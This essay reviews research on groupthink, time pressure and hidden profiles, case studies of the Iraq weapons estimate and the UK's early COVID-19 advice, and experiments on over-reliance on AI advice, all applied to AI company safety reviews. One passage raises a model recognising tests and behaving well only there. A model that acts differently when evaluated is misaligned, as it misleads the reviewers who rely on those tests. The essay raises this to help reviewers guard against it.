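In the early 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain why able, well-informed advisers had backed disastrous policies, such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He blamed groupthink, a group's pursuit of agreement at the expense of testing its options. He developed the idea by comparing several American disasters with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), Aldag and Fuller set out the full model:

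| Stage | What Janis included |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | Members value belonging to the group |
| Faults in how the group is organised | Insulation from outsiders; a leader who pushes a preferred option; no habit of working methodically; members with similar backgrounds and beliefs |
| A provocative situation | An outside threat, with little hope of a better option than the leader's; low self-esteem after recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma |
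| Symptoms | Feeling invulnerable; believing the group is moral; explaining away warnings; stereotyping outsiders; keeping doubts to oneself; thinking everyone agrees; pressing dissenters to conform; "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information |
| Defects in the decision | Considering too few options and too few goals; not re-examining the chosen option or the rejected ones; searching poorly for information; reading it selectively; making no contingency plans |

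In this model, cohesion and the other conditions create a drive for agreement. Cohesion is necessary for that drive but not sufficient. The drive produces the symptoms, which lead to the defects, and the defects make success unlikely.

Stress gives groups much of their motive for ignoring warnings. Irving Janis and Leon Mann argued that people facing a painful decision often protect themselves this way, and that members of a close-knit group do it together by reassuring one another. They have more reason to do so when they don't expect to find a better option.

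The leaders of an AI company might be old friends who have just learned that a rival is about to overtake them. The chief executive wants to rely on a new model, and nobody can think of another way to keep up. One of the leaders doubts a test result but assumes that she is the only one, so she says nothing. The others, some of whom have doubts too, take her silence for agreement.

### When threat helps a group and when it harms one

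Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues tested whether threat and cohesion together lead to bad decisions in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992). They asked 180 students, in groups of three, to advise a factory where work kept piling up in front of an ageing worker. They scored each solution from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers scored 1 because none were available in the case, moving the ageing worker off the line scored 3, and rotating everyone through the jobs each hour scored 7.

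To create a threat, the researchers set up a video camera and told groups that recordings of badly functioning groups would be shown in training courses. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a name and name tags and had members spend five minutes listing what they had in common. The less cohesive groups had no name and listed their differences.

| Average quality of solution | Low threat | High threat |
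|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Threat improved the solutions of loose groups by about 1.5 points and worsened those of cohesive groups by about 1 point. The decline in cohesive groups was not significant by itself, but there was clear evidence that threat affected the two kinds of group differently. The same pressure can therefore help one group and harm another, as it seems to do with individuals.

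In a later experiment with 123 students, all in cohesive groups, the groups under threat again produced worse solutions (scoring 2.17, compared with 3.66 for groups that faced no threat). A third set of groups faced the same threat but had an excuse for doing badly, because the researchers played background music and told them, falsely, that it would probably harm their performance. These groups scored 3.68, about the same as the groups that faced no threat. Turner and colleagues concluded that threatened groups do badly because they are busy protecting their image, and that an excuse frees them to work on the problem.

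This result suggests that a company should avoid making a safety review a test of the reviewers' competence. It might say in advance that its tests are immature and that an inconclusive answer is acceptable. Turner and colleagues warn that Janis's advice to hold a "second-chance" meeting could backfire if members use it to defend the group's image again.

The results gave less support to the rest of the model. Cohesive groups said they were more comfortable raising objections, not less, and threatened groups in the first experiment said that dissent annoyed them less. Neither threat nor cohesion changed how many options people reported or how many facts they remembered. In the later experiment, threatened groups took about 26 minutes and unthreatened groups about 20, so rushing doesn't explain the threatened groups' poor performance.

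Turner and colleagues point out that people may not notice their own groupthink. A group that tolerates minor objections can sincerely believe that it welcomes dissent. This is plausible, but it makes groupthink theory harder to test, since a group's denial that it has the symptoms would no longer count against the theory.

### Which links have support

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed case studies and 11 laboratory studies of groupthink. The evidence for each link varies greatly:

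| Link in the model | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A directive leader limits discussion | Fairly consistent support from experiments and cases |
| Poor procedures limit discussion | Some support |
| Insulation from outsiders leads to groupthink | Support from cases; mixed results in the only laboratory study |
| Cohesion leads to groupthink | Weak, and sometimes the reverse |
| Time pressure leads to groupthink | None in two comparisons of historical cases |
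| A poor process leads to a poor outcome | Support from 19 international crises |

In one experiment in the review, groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions, and tended to accept the leader's choice if they heard it early. The evidence is much weaker for cohesion, which Janis thought most important. A meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, though cohesion may do harm in large groups when it comes from members liking one another.

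The finding on time pressure is weaker than it looks. Aldag and Fuller note that all the decisions in one of the two comparisons involved cohesive groups under severe threat, so the researcher had no calm cases to compare them with. The evidence from the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 despite engineers' warnings, is also ambiguous. Statements pointing to groupthink became relatively more common in the last day before the launch. The approaching deadline may have stifled debate, but any group about to decide will show more agreement.

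Aldag and Fuller mainly object that no study had tested the whole model or produced results entirely consistent with it. They also think its best-supported link is nearly true by definition, because a leader who discourages alternatives will hear fewer of them. Most of the supporting cases are disasters, and, as with quick diagnoses, knowing that a decision ended badly can make the process behind it look worse than it was. Hindsight also weakens the evidence from the 19 crises, because researchers rely on accounts by historians who knew how each one ended.

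Defenders reply that groupthink is a syndrome, so a case need not show every symptom. Some of Janis's symptoms can't appear in some situations, as when a group has no opponent to stereotype. Esser argues that there were too few good studies to justify abandoning the theory. Many experimenters tried to create cohesion by telling strangers they would get on, which poorly reproduces the cohesion of a president's inner circle. *Anxiety and defective decision making* also defends Janis's view that anxiety triggers groupthink, but offers theoretical arguments rather than a new test.

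*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) reports that no published study supports the claim that groupthink needs all its conditions, or that it gets worse as more of them are present. The paper defends a looser version of the theory, in which the effects depend on the particular combination of conditions. This version fits the evidence better but predicts much less. Janis himself wanted investigators to find practically all the symptoms before calling something groupthink. People rarely apply that standard when they accuse a group of groupthink, as critics did with scientists who advised governments on COVID-19.

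A company can use the better-supported parts without settling the argument. Its chief executive could stay out of the first discussion of a model, and reviewers could follow a fixed procedure for considering reasons to refuse it. Holding people accountable for the decision may also help. In an experiment that Esser describes, members of groups who expected to be held accountable found it harder to agree and were less willing to make risky decisions, especially if they were accountable as individuals. Reviewers can still have the benefit of an excuse if they are accountable for how carefully they reason but are not blamed for an inconclusive result.

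### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also choose badly when nobody is afraid to speak. Suppose four reviewers are choosing between two AI models for safety research. All four know the same three merits of model A. Model B has four merits, and each reviewer knows a different one. Every reviewer therefore sees A ahead by three to one, but their combined knowledge puts B ahead by four to three, a situation psychologists call a hidden profile.

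The reviewers can find the better model only by pooling what they know, and the odds are against them. If each person mentions any fact they know with probability *q*, the average number of merits the group hears about is:

A: 3 × (1 − (1 − *q*)⁴)

B: 4 × *q*

A shared merit goes unmentioned only if all four people leave it out, while a merit known to one person depends on that person alone. If a deadline shortens the discussion, *q* falls:

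| Chance that a person mentions a fact (*q*) | A's merits mentioned | B's merits mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The shorter discussion loses 19 per cent of A's merits and 40 per cent of B's. This can happen even if nobody hides anything or favours A.

Another problem in real groups is that members arrive with a preference. *Quality of group decisions by board members* describes a tendency for groups to stick with whatever most members preferred before the discussion. Discussion still helped in *Process gains in group decision making*, where groups chose better than their members had on average beforehand, but not as well as people did when the researchers removed the faults of group discussion. Even then, people did not always find the best option, so sharing the facts isn't always enough.

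### Hurried groups and unshared facts

In *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (2002), Bowman gave 118 groups of three students a choice between two imaginary cholesterol drugs. Each student was told about only some of the better drug's benefits and only some of the worse drug's problems, and 87 per cent preferred the worse drug before the discussion. Every group could enter a lottery for $60 by choosing correctly, but half were told that speed would also count and had a stopwatch in front of them.

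The hurried groups talked for less than 4 minutes on average, compared with about 12 for the others, and chose the better drug less often. Groups that chose correctly had generally talked for longer. The overall difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant within any of the experiment's three conditions.

In those conditions, some groups had to rely on memory, some kept their information sheets, and in others each member had a sheet with the facts only that member knew underlined. Groups with underlined sheets chose correctly most often. *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), by Bowman and Gwen Wittenbaum, reports that groups working from memory talked more about facts every member had, while groups with sheets talked more about unshared facts, especially when they were not in a hurry.

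Other experiments have produced conflicting results on when time pressure does harm. In 1999 Janice Kelly and Steven Karau found that it worsened choices when people slightly preferred the wrong drug, but seemed to improve them when people strongly preferred it. The improvement was not statistically significant, and Bowman suggests that the hurried groups may have been more careful because they had been asked to imagine reporting to the company's president. *Group interaction and group decision-making* found the opposite pattern, with harm only when the members' information strongly favoured the wrong drug. On balance, time pressure probably makes hidden profiles harder to solve, and *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012) concludes from a wider review that it generally impairs group performance.

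In 2004 Kelly and Timothy Loving studied when groups under time pressure lose information. People who were put under time pressure before reading the facts remembered as much as unhurried people. The loss came later, during discussion, when members left out what they judged less important. So a company's reviewers may still know the crucial fact when they meet to decide, but leave it out. Asking each of them to write down beforehand what they know that others might not would make that less likely, and would take only a few minutes.

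### Rigid organisations and distracted team members

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981 that individuals, groups and organisations respond to threat in similar ways, by taking in less information, concentrating control among fewer people and falling back on well-practised responses. Like individual habits, this threat rigidity is most dangerous when the situation has changed. An example would be a company that responds to an alarming new model by letting three executives decide, using the procedure that worked for the last model.

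In an experiment described by Aldag and Fuller, Gladstein and Reilly threatened groups playing a management game. The groups felt more stress and used less information, but influence did not become concentrated in fewer people. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* reports that, among 31 groups of male students, large increases in perceived threat went with worse problem solving whether cohesion rose or stayed the same. This result counts against Janis's expectation that cohesion would matter, though solving problems badly may also have made groups feel more threatened.

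Stress can make people focus either more or less on their group. In 1999 James Driskell, Eduardo Salas and Joan Johnston reported that people under stress lost some of their team perspective, thinking more about their own part of the task and less about the team. Teams whose members did this performed worse. This is almost the reverse of groupthink, in which people care too much about the group, but it could have the same result. An engineer might fail to tell her colleagues about an odd test result either to preserve harmony or because she is too absorbed in her own work.

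Time pressure can increase people's need for closure, which may also affect how they treat one another. *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure* (Kearney, 2022) describes an argument by Arie Kruglanski and colleagues that hurried people become "group-centric", meaning that they favour their own group, press for agreement and reject views that differ from the majority's. Kruglanski and Donna Webster reported in 1991 that group members judged a dissenter more harshly when the deadline was close. A reviewer would therefore do better to raise an objection early, but may not discover the problem until late.

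Good management can reduce some of these effects. *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion?* (2014), a field study of 111 project teams, found that the effect of time pressure on a team depended partly on how actively its leader managed the team's time. The effect also did not rise or fall steadily as pressure increased.

### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In September 2002 US senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons. The agencies usually take months to write one but finished this one in about three weeks. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Congress authorised the use of force less than two weeks later. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

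In 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed groupthink for errors in intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes. It found that analysts shared a presumption that the programmes were active, treated ambiguous evidence as proof, played down contrary evidence, and failed to use their methods for challenging assumptions, such as asking a separate team to argue the other side. Several of these faults are on Janis's list of defects.

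Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had taken part in a CIA review of the failure, objected that this was not groupthink in Janis's sense. Janis was describing small, close-knit groups whose members want to stay on good terms. The Iraq analysts worked in different agencies, some of which were rivals and disagreed openly. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgment in the estimate itself. Foreign intelligence services, including some whose governments opposed the war, also believed that Iraq had such weapons, and pressure to get along with American colleagues in a meeting cannot explain their belief.

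Jervis thought the analysts had started from a plausible assumption, since Iraq had used chemical weapons before and was obstructing inspectors, and had then interpreted each new report in light of it. He believed better analysis would have made them less certain but might not have changed their conclusion.

His objection is convincing about the cause, though the committee was right about many of the faults. It also suggests that the three-week deadline cannot fully explain the mistake, because foreign services without that deadline made a similar one. The hurry may still have done harm by leaving little time to recheck doubtful sources or ask why the evidence was so thin.

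The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is pressure within a small group, it should help if the leader says less and dissenters are protected. If the problem is an assumption shared by a whole field, a second panel of experts may repeat the mistake. For instance, reviewers at an AI company could all assume that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. Before judging the results, they could ask whether the results would look different if the model had recognised the tests. If they would look much the same, further agreement among the reviewers should not make them more confident.

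## How scientific advisers judged the first weeks of COVID-19

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised the British government in early 2020. Like the analysts who wrote the Iraq estimate, its scientists had poor data, little time and a set of shared assumptions. SAGE held its 18th meeting on COVID-19 on 23 March, the day the government ordered a lockdown. The minutes record what the group believed at each meeting, before anyone knew the outcome. SAGE was slow to recognise how fast the virus was spreading, but the timing of its mistakes suggests that stress was not the main reason.

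### Why the doubling time mattered

An epidemic that spreads freely doubles at regular intervals. If *d* is the doubling time in days, then:

cases after *t* days = cases now × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Over 18 days, cases grow 64-fold if they double every three days, but only 8-fold if they double every six. A hospital that plans for the slower epidemic and gets the faster one will have eight times as many patients as it expected.

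The doubling time also determines whether a government has time to try mild measures first. Suppose COVID-19 patients occupy a sixteenth of a country's intensive care beds. Four doublings will fill every bed, which takes 24 days in the slower epidemic and 12 in the faster one. SAGE expected new measures to take two to three weeks to show results, so ministers could tighten measures that failed in the slower epidemic, but in the faster one the beds would be full before anyone knew whether the measures had worked.

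A rough formula links the doubling time to *R*, the number of people each infected person infects, and *T*, the time between one case and the next:

doubling time ≈ *T* × ln 2 ÷ ln *R*

On 11 February, SAGE estimated that each infected person infected two to three others, with about six days between one infection and the next (*SAGE 6 minutes*, 2020). At those rates, infections would double every 3.8 to 6 days, so the estimates were consistent with epidemics that called for very different responses.

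### January and February: a plan made for flu

At its first meeting, on 22 January, SAGE thought the data from China too uncertain to support a reliable worst case (*Precautionary SAGE 1 minutes*, 2020). Six days later, it estimated that cases were doubling every three to four days and agreed to base the UK's worst case on existing plans for pandemic flu (*SAGE 2 minutes*, 2020). By 4 February, its estimate was four to five days. It kept the flu assumptions because it had no better data (*SAGE 4 minutes*, 2020). A week later, when the UK had eight confirmed cases, SAGE decided not to discuss the doubling time or other key variables again unless significant new data arrived.

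This resembles premature closure, but the advisers had said what would make them reopen the question, and a busy group can't debate everything at every meeting. New data on the UK could come only from testing, and the UK was testing few people. SAGE believed the country could not expand testing much that winter. On 25 February it also judged wider surveillance would add little. It had low confidence in its models but thought more work was unlikely to change their conclusions soon, according to *SAGE 10 minutes* (2020). More time alone might not have helped, but better testing could have strengthened the evidence.

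SAGE took the possible number of deaths seriously despite the flu plans. *SAGE 11 minutes* (2020), from 27 February, gives a worst case in which 80 per cent of the population catch the virus and 1 per cent of those die. In a country of 66 million people, that is about 528,000 deaths. A briefing slide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gave 525,000.

The plans may have done more harm by encouraging the belief that a pandemic could be slowed but not stopped. On 25 February SAGE concluded that no combination of measures would halt an epidemic. But at the same meeting it discussed evidence from Hong Kong, Wuhan and Singapore that such measures could cut *R* by 50 to 60 per cent, and thought a similar reduction was realistic in the UK. If *R* starts at 2.5, a 50 per cent cut leaves it at 1.25, so cases keep growing, while a 60 per cent cut brings it to 1, which stops the growth. SAGE's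 firm conclusion therefore depended on a difference that its models were too imprecise to determine.

### Early March: time apparently to spare

On 3 March SAGE found no evidence that cancelling large events would be effective, according to *SAGE 12 minutes* (2020). A minister could easily take this to mean that cancelling them would not work, when it might mean only that nobody had good evidence. SAGE asked its members that day to add statements of confidence to their estimates, but it did so only occasionally afterwards.

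Two days later, SAGE still thought the UK was in the containment phase. It recommended starting home isolation within one to two weeks and isolating vulnerable people about two weeks after that. It thought stopping people from mixing in places such as restaurants and bars would reduce transmission but be very difficult to implement (*SAGE 13 minutes*, 2020).

By 10 March SAGE thought the UK might have 5,000 to 10,000 cases. In *SAGE 14 minutes* (2020), it placed the country four to five weeks behind Italy and 10 to 14 weeks from the peak of an unmitigated epidemic. It also agreed that the government would ask people with symptoms to stay at home when about 100 patients in total had needed intensive care, and introduce two further measures when the total reached 100 to 300.

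Agreeing on triggers in advance is sensible because it gives people less room to hesitate later. But SAGE expected the further measures to follow one to three weeks after the first. If cases double every three days, they rise from 100 to 300 in less than five days, so a timetable that looked cautious for a slow epidemic would leave very little time to prepare.

Advisers also worried that people would not comply for long. On 13 March, according to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), they thought quarantine became harder to follow over time. They called the evidence for this "not strong" but the effect "intuitive", and added that the risk was no reason to delay a measure that the spread of the disease justified. Behavioural scientists had little experience of asking a whole country to stay at home, so they had not had the feedback that would have made their intuition reliable.

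### What changed between 13 and 23 March

SAGE learned on 13 March that the data in its models were five to seven days old, so the UK had more cases than SAGE had thought. It still believed the epidemic was on broadly the same course. That belief mattered because old data understate cases far more when an epidemic is growing fast. In six days, cases double if the doubling time is six days but quadruple if it is three.

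At the same meeting, SAGE asked the NHS to tell its modellers how many critical care beds each UK nation had. By 16 March it had clear figures and advised further social distancing as soon as possible. *SAGE 16 minutes* (2020) attributes the change to accumulating data, including data on critical care capacity. SAGE already knew the virus was dangerous, but it had now compared the likely number of patients with the number of beds. It also decided to base its advice on what the NHS needed and what the models showed, rather than on the limited evidence about compliance.

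Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser and SAGE's chair, later gave a different reason. In evidence to MPs in July 2020, which the blog julesandjames (2023) quotes, he said the advice changed because the doubling time had fallen to three days instead of six or seven. The minutes give a slower recognition:

| Date in 2020 | SAGE's estimate of the doubling time |
|---|---|
| 28 January | 3 to 4 days |
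| 4 and 11 February | 4 to 5 days |
| 16 March | 5 to 6 days |
| 18 March | 5 to 7 days |
| 23 March | 3 to 4 days, for intensive care patients |

Vallance may have been recalling what the modellers told him before the whole group agreed. Several estimates of the doubling time were in use at once. Neil Ferguson, a modeller on SAGE, told the journalist Robert Peston on 17 March that the new estimate was 4.3 days (Peston, 2020, *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak*). But the official record from the week the advice changed doesn't support the claim that SAGE simply saw a three-day doubling time and acted on it.

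On 18 March SAGE backed closing schools and put the UK two to four weeks behind Italy. This gap was shorter than SAGE had previously estimated, but Italy's epidemic was advancing too, so the change was mainly a correction. *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020) lists Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as a data scientist who took part in the meeting. Five days later, according to *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), the group warned that London could run out of NHS capacity within ten days. The number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. Patients usually reach intensive care a week or two after infection, so this rate reflected how fast the virus had been spreading earlier in March, when SAGE thought it had more time.

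### Two verdicts and a disputed number

In October 2021 two committees of MPs published *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, which ranked the early response among the worst public health failures in the country's history. The committees found that ministers had deliberately taken a gradual approach on scientists' advice, and they blamed this partly on groupthink.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, judged the scientists less harshly than the governments in its November 2025 report on political decisions. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, concluded that SAGE gave high-quality advice under intense pressure, although unclear government objectives limited its usefulness. She described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025) adds that earlier restrictions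 might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

The inquiry also estimated that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. A reduction of this size is plausible. If infections double every six days, a country that acts a week earlier starts with fewer than half as many, and if they double every three days, it starts with a fifth as many. But the figure comes from a single model, which Edward Knock and colleagues published in 2021. They estimated that earlier action would have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with an interval from 15,900 to 38,400, so it could have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

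In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticised the inquiry's summary for claiming that modelling had "established" the reduction. It also reports that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 figure therefore estimates the combined effect of both changes. Ordering the lockdown on 16 March without changing anything before that date would presumably have saved fewer lives.

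In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definite but stood by the conclusion that the lockdown came a week late. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further, arguing that the inquiry had treated speculative modelling as historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). These objections are a good reason not to rely on the exact number, but they do less to weaken the case for acting earlier, which also rests on how quickly cases were growing and on other evidence to the inquiry.

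In a written statement on the day of publication, Prime Minister Starmer (2025) acknowledged the suffering the pandemic caused and the inquiry's finding that governments had repeated their mistakes.

### Which explanations fit the mistakes

Poor data best explain why SAGE misjudged the speed of the epidemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says decision-makers did not see how far the virus had spread partly because testing and surveillance were limited. But this only partly excuses the advisers, because SAGE had thought wider surveillance would add little.

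The advisers' remit better explains why they were slow to study a lockdown. A submission in SAGE's defence, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), stresses that SAGE's job was to advise, not decide. In practice, members had to guess which policies ministers would consider. John Edmunds, a modeller, told the inquiry that he and his colleagues spent too little time on lockdown in early March because he was unsure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. The same could happen at an AI company if its reviewers never study the effects of a six-month delay because they assume the chief executive would refuse one. Leaders could prevent this by asking for an assessment of every serious option, including ones they dislike.

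Ministers' own choices matter most for the delays that SAGE did not recommend. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that the health secretary's assurances had hidden the need for more action. *Decision making in a crisis*, a report from the Institute for Government, blames the lack of a long-term strategy, confusion about responsibilities and poor use of evidence. In July 2020 Vallance noted that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, "just couldn't get" doubling times. Vallance wrote this months after the lockdown, but it suggests that a correct estimate may be of little use to a leader who doesn't understand its implications.

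Groupthink is harder to assess. Many of the modellers came from just two institutions, and SAGE's minutes recorded a consensus view, often leaving out dissent. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on its modelling group, told the inquiry that this might have given an impression of groupthink. But the omissions don't show that dissent was suppressed in the meetings. SAGE was also a large group with changing membership, unlike the close-knit groups that Janis described. Shared assumptions about flu explain its early views at least as well as a desire to get along.

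The timing suggests that stress is a poor explanation for SAGE's early judgments. SAGE adopted the flu assumptions in January and settled its key estimates in February, when the UK had few known cases. It changed its advice in mid-March, when the pressure was much greater. Nobody measured the advisers' stress, so it may still have affected individual judgments. Lack of time did affect who took part. Lucy Yardley, who later co-chaired the behavioural group, told the inquiry that there had been no time to search systematically for a wider range of members.

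Hindsight makes some of SAGE's judgments look worse than they were. On 13 March its members agreed unanimously that completely suppressing the virus would lead to a second peak. Britain did have a second wave, but by December 2020 it also had a vaccine, which few people could have counted on in March and which made delaying infections much more valuable.

One criticism that doesn't depend on hindsight is that even a reasonable central estimate of the doubling time can lead people to prepare for far too few patients. Suppose advisers think doubling times of three and six days are equally likely. They should expect cases to grow 36-fold over 18 days, the average of 64-fold and 8-fold growth. If they instead plan for the middle value of 4.5 days, they will expect only 16-fold growth.

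### Forecasts with a score

Surveys from the same period show that individual experts were also too sure of their forecasts. In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict four figures about infections and deaths. For each figure, people gave a range they were 75 per cent sure would contain the answer.

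On average, only 1.8 of each expert's four ranges contained the answer, when three would have if the experts had been well calibrated. Their median forecast for UK deaths by the end of 2020 was 30,000, and the actual number was about 75,000. The public did worse, including people who scored well on a test of numeracy. The four questions were related, so one surprise could have made several answers wrong, but the experts' ranges should have allowed for surprises.

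Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich surveyed specialists in infectious disease modelling 13 times between February and May 2020. In mid-March, the specialists greatly underestimated how many cases the United States would report two weeks later. The average of their forecasts was more consistently accurate than any one specialist's, but it was rarely the most accurate forecast and could not correct a mistake they all shared.

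These people were overconfident even though they were answering questionnaires rather than running a government response, so the pressure of SAGE's meetings may not have been needed to produce mistakes of this kind.

### "Not airborne"

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spread mainly in droplets, which soon fall to the ground, and advised people to keep at least a metre apart and wash their hands. If people can also catch it from tiny particles that stay in the air, they need good ventilation too, and a metre may not be enough indoors.

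Evidence of airborne spread soon emerged. On 10 March, 61 people attended a choir rehearsal in Washington state, including one who already had symptoms. As many as 52 of the other 60 became ill, which is hard to explain by touch and large droplets alone. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne transmission. Days later, the WHO accepted that it could not rule this out in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. In 2021 it added inhaled particles to its public explanation of how the virus spreads, and that December it used the word "airborne".

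Part of the dispute was over the word "airborne", which specialists in infection control had long reserved for diseases such as measles that spread easily over long distances. Many also believed that only very small particles could stay in the air for long, and wanted direct proof before changing their advice. A shortage of high-grade masks may have made them more reluctant to change it.

The WHO did not fully revise its March statement on airborne spread until the following year. A deadline might explain the hasty statement, but the delay looks more like freezing on an answer, made harder to correct because an organisation has to admit its mistake in public. The WHO could have avoided much of the problem by saying that it had little evidence of airborne spread and was still investigating.

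### A trial that started in days

The RECOVERY trial shows that scientists could also work fast and get the right answer. Peter Horby, who sat on SAGE, led it with Martin Landray at the University of Oxford. They enrolled their first patient on 19 March 2020, about nine days after drafting the plan. The date in SAGE's minutes, 19 February, must be an error, because advisers were still reviewing possible trial designs on 27 February.

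Hospitals across the UK randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several existing drugs. Doctors disagreed about dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and the WHO had advised against using steroids routinely. In June the researchers reported results for 2,104 patients who received it and 4,321 who did not:

| Patients' condition at the start | Died within 28 days, usual care | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone |
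|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| Receiving oxygen only | 26.2% | 23.3% |
| Receiving neither | 14.0% | 17.8% |

The RECOVERY trial found that dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen, and may have harmed them. Doctors would have struggled to learn this from experience, because many patients recover or die whatever drug they receive. The same trial found that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were prescribing, did not reduce deaths.

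RECOVERY succeeded because its researchers tested the drugs in a large randomized trial, with a procedure simple enough for busy hospitals, and did not have to rely on intuition. An AI company could prepare similarly by designing its tests and agreeing on which results would make it reject a model before it has a model to approve. But RECOVERY's researchers could count deaths within 28 days, and a company has no equally clear sign that a model is misaligned.

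## Whether rushed people rely too much on AI advice

In crunch time, people judging alignment evidence would probably depend on AI systems to run many of the tests and summarise the results, and they would have little time to check that work. Most experiments suggest that hurried people rely more on AI advice. This helps them when the AI is right, but in some experiments it also made them accept more of its mistakes.

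### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, as when a driver follows a navigation app down a flooded road. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, such as the app's accurate warning about a traffic jam. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output instead of looking for information oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on aviation. The bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

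*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the early studies and found that both experts and novices monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. A deadline also leaves less attention for each task, so it could plausibly have the same effect.

Researchers count over-reliance in different ways, which makes their rates hard to compare. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors gave wrong answers in 66 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 75.5 per cent for lay people. Some of these answers would have been wrong without the AI. A stricter measure counts only the right answers that people abandon after seeing wrong advice.

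### Medicine for aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for treating it. The best medicine scored 1, a less suitable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. An AI assistant recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, and a less suitable one and a wrong one 20 per cent each, so its recommendations alone would have averaged 0.70.

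In the main experiment, 316 people solved as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. Some saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when someone gave the AI's answer and that answer was not the best one.

| AI advice | Score, no time pressure | Score, time pressure | Over-reliance, no time pressure | Over-reliance, time pressure |
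|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure made people over-rely much more on AI advice that came with the puzzle. Their scores barely fell, but hurried people without AI did much worse. Hurried people with AI outscored unhurried people without it (0.74 to 0.66) and took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 86. That comparison is uncertain because few people worked without AI and their scores varied widely.

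Some of the rise in over-reliance may have little to do with trusting the AI. A hurried person who settles for any medicine that works will sometimes pick the same second-best medicine as the AI without being influenced by its advice.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without time pressure. Over-reliance rose only from 51 to 56 per cent under time pressure, which could be chance. But people who had been rushed kept working fast after the pressure was removed, so the blocks without it were not a reliable baseline. If professionals do the same, a company that gives its reviewers extra time after months of rushing may find that they don't use it.

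### Hurry after making up one's mind

Time pressure can also make people rely too little on AI advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make their final decision. People generally stuck to their first response, and they probably need time to reconsider it. The effect of having less time to look at the problem beforehand depended on the task.

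In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) applied time pressure before people saw the AI's advice. They showed 129 participants pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, participants saw a face recognition system's decision and could change their answers. Participants knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

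The system raised people's average accuracy from 65 to 79 per cent, and it helped most when they had seen the photographs for only 2 seconds. People corrected 1,513 mistakes by switching to its answer and introduced 138. They would have done better still by accepting all its decisions, so under-reliance lowered their accuracy more than over-reliance did.

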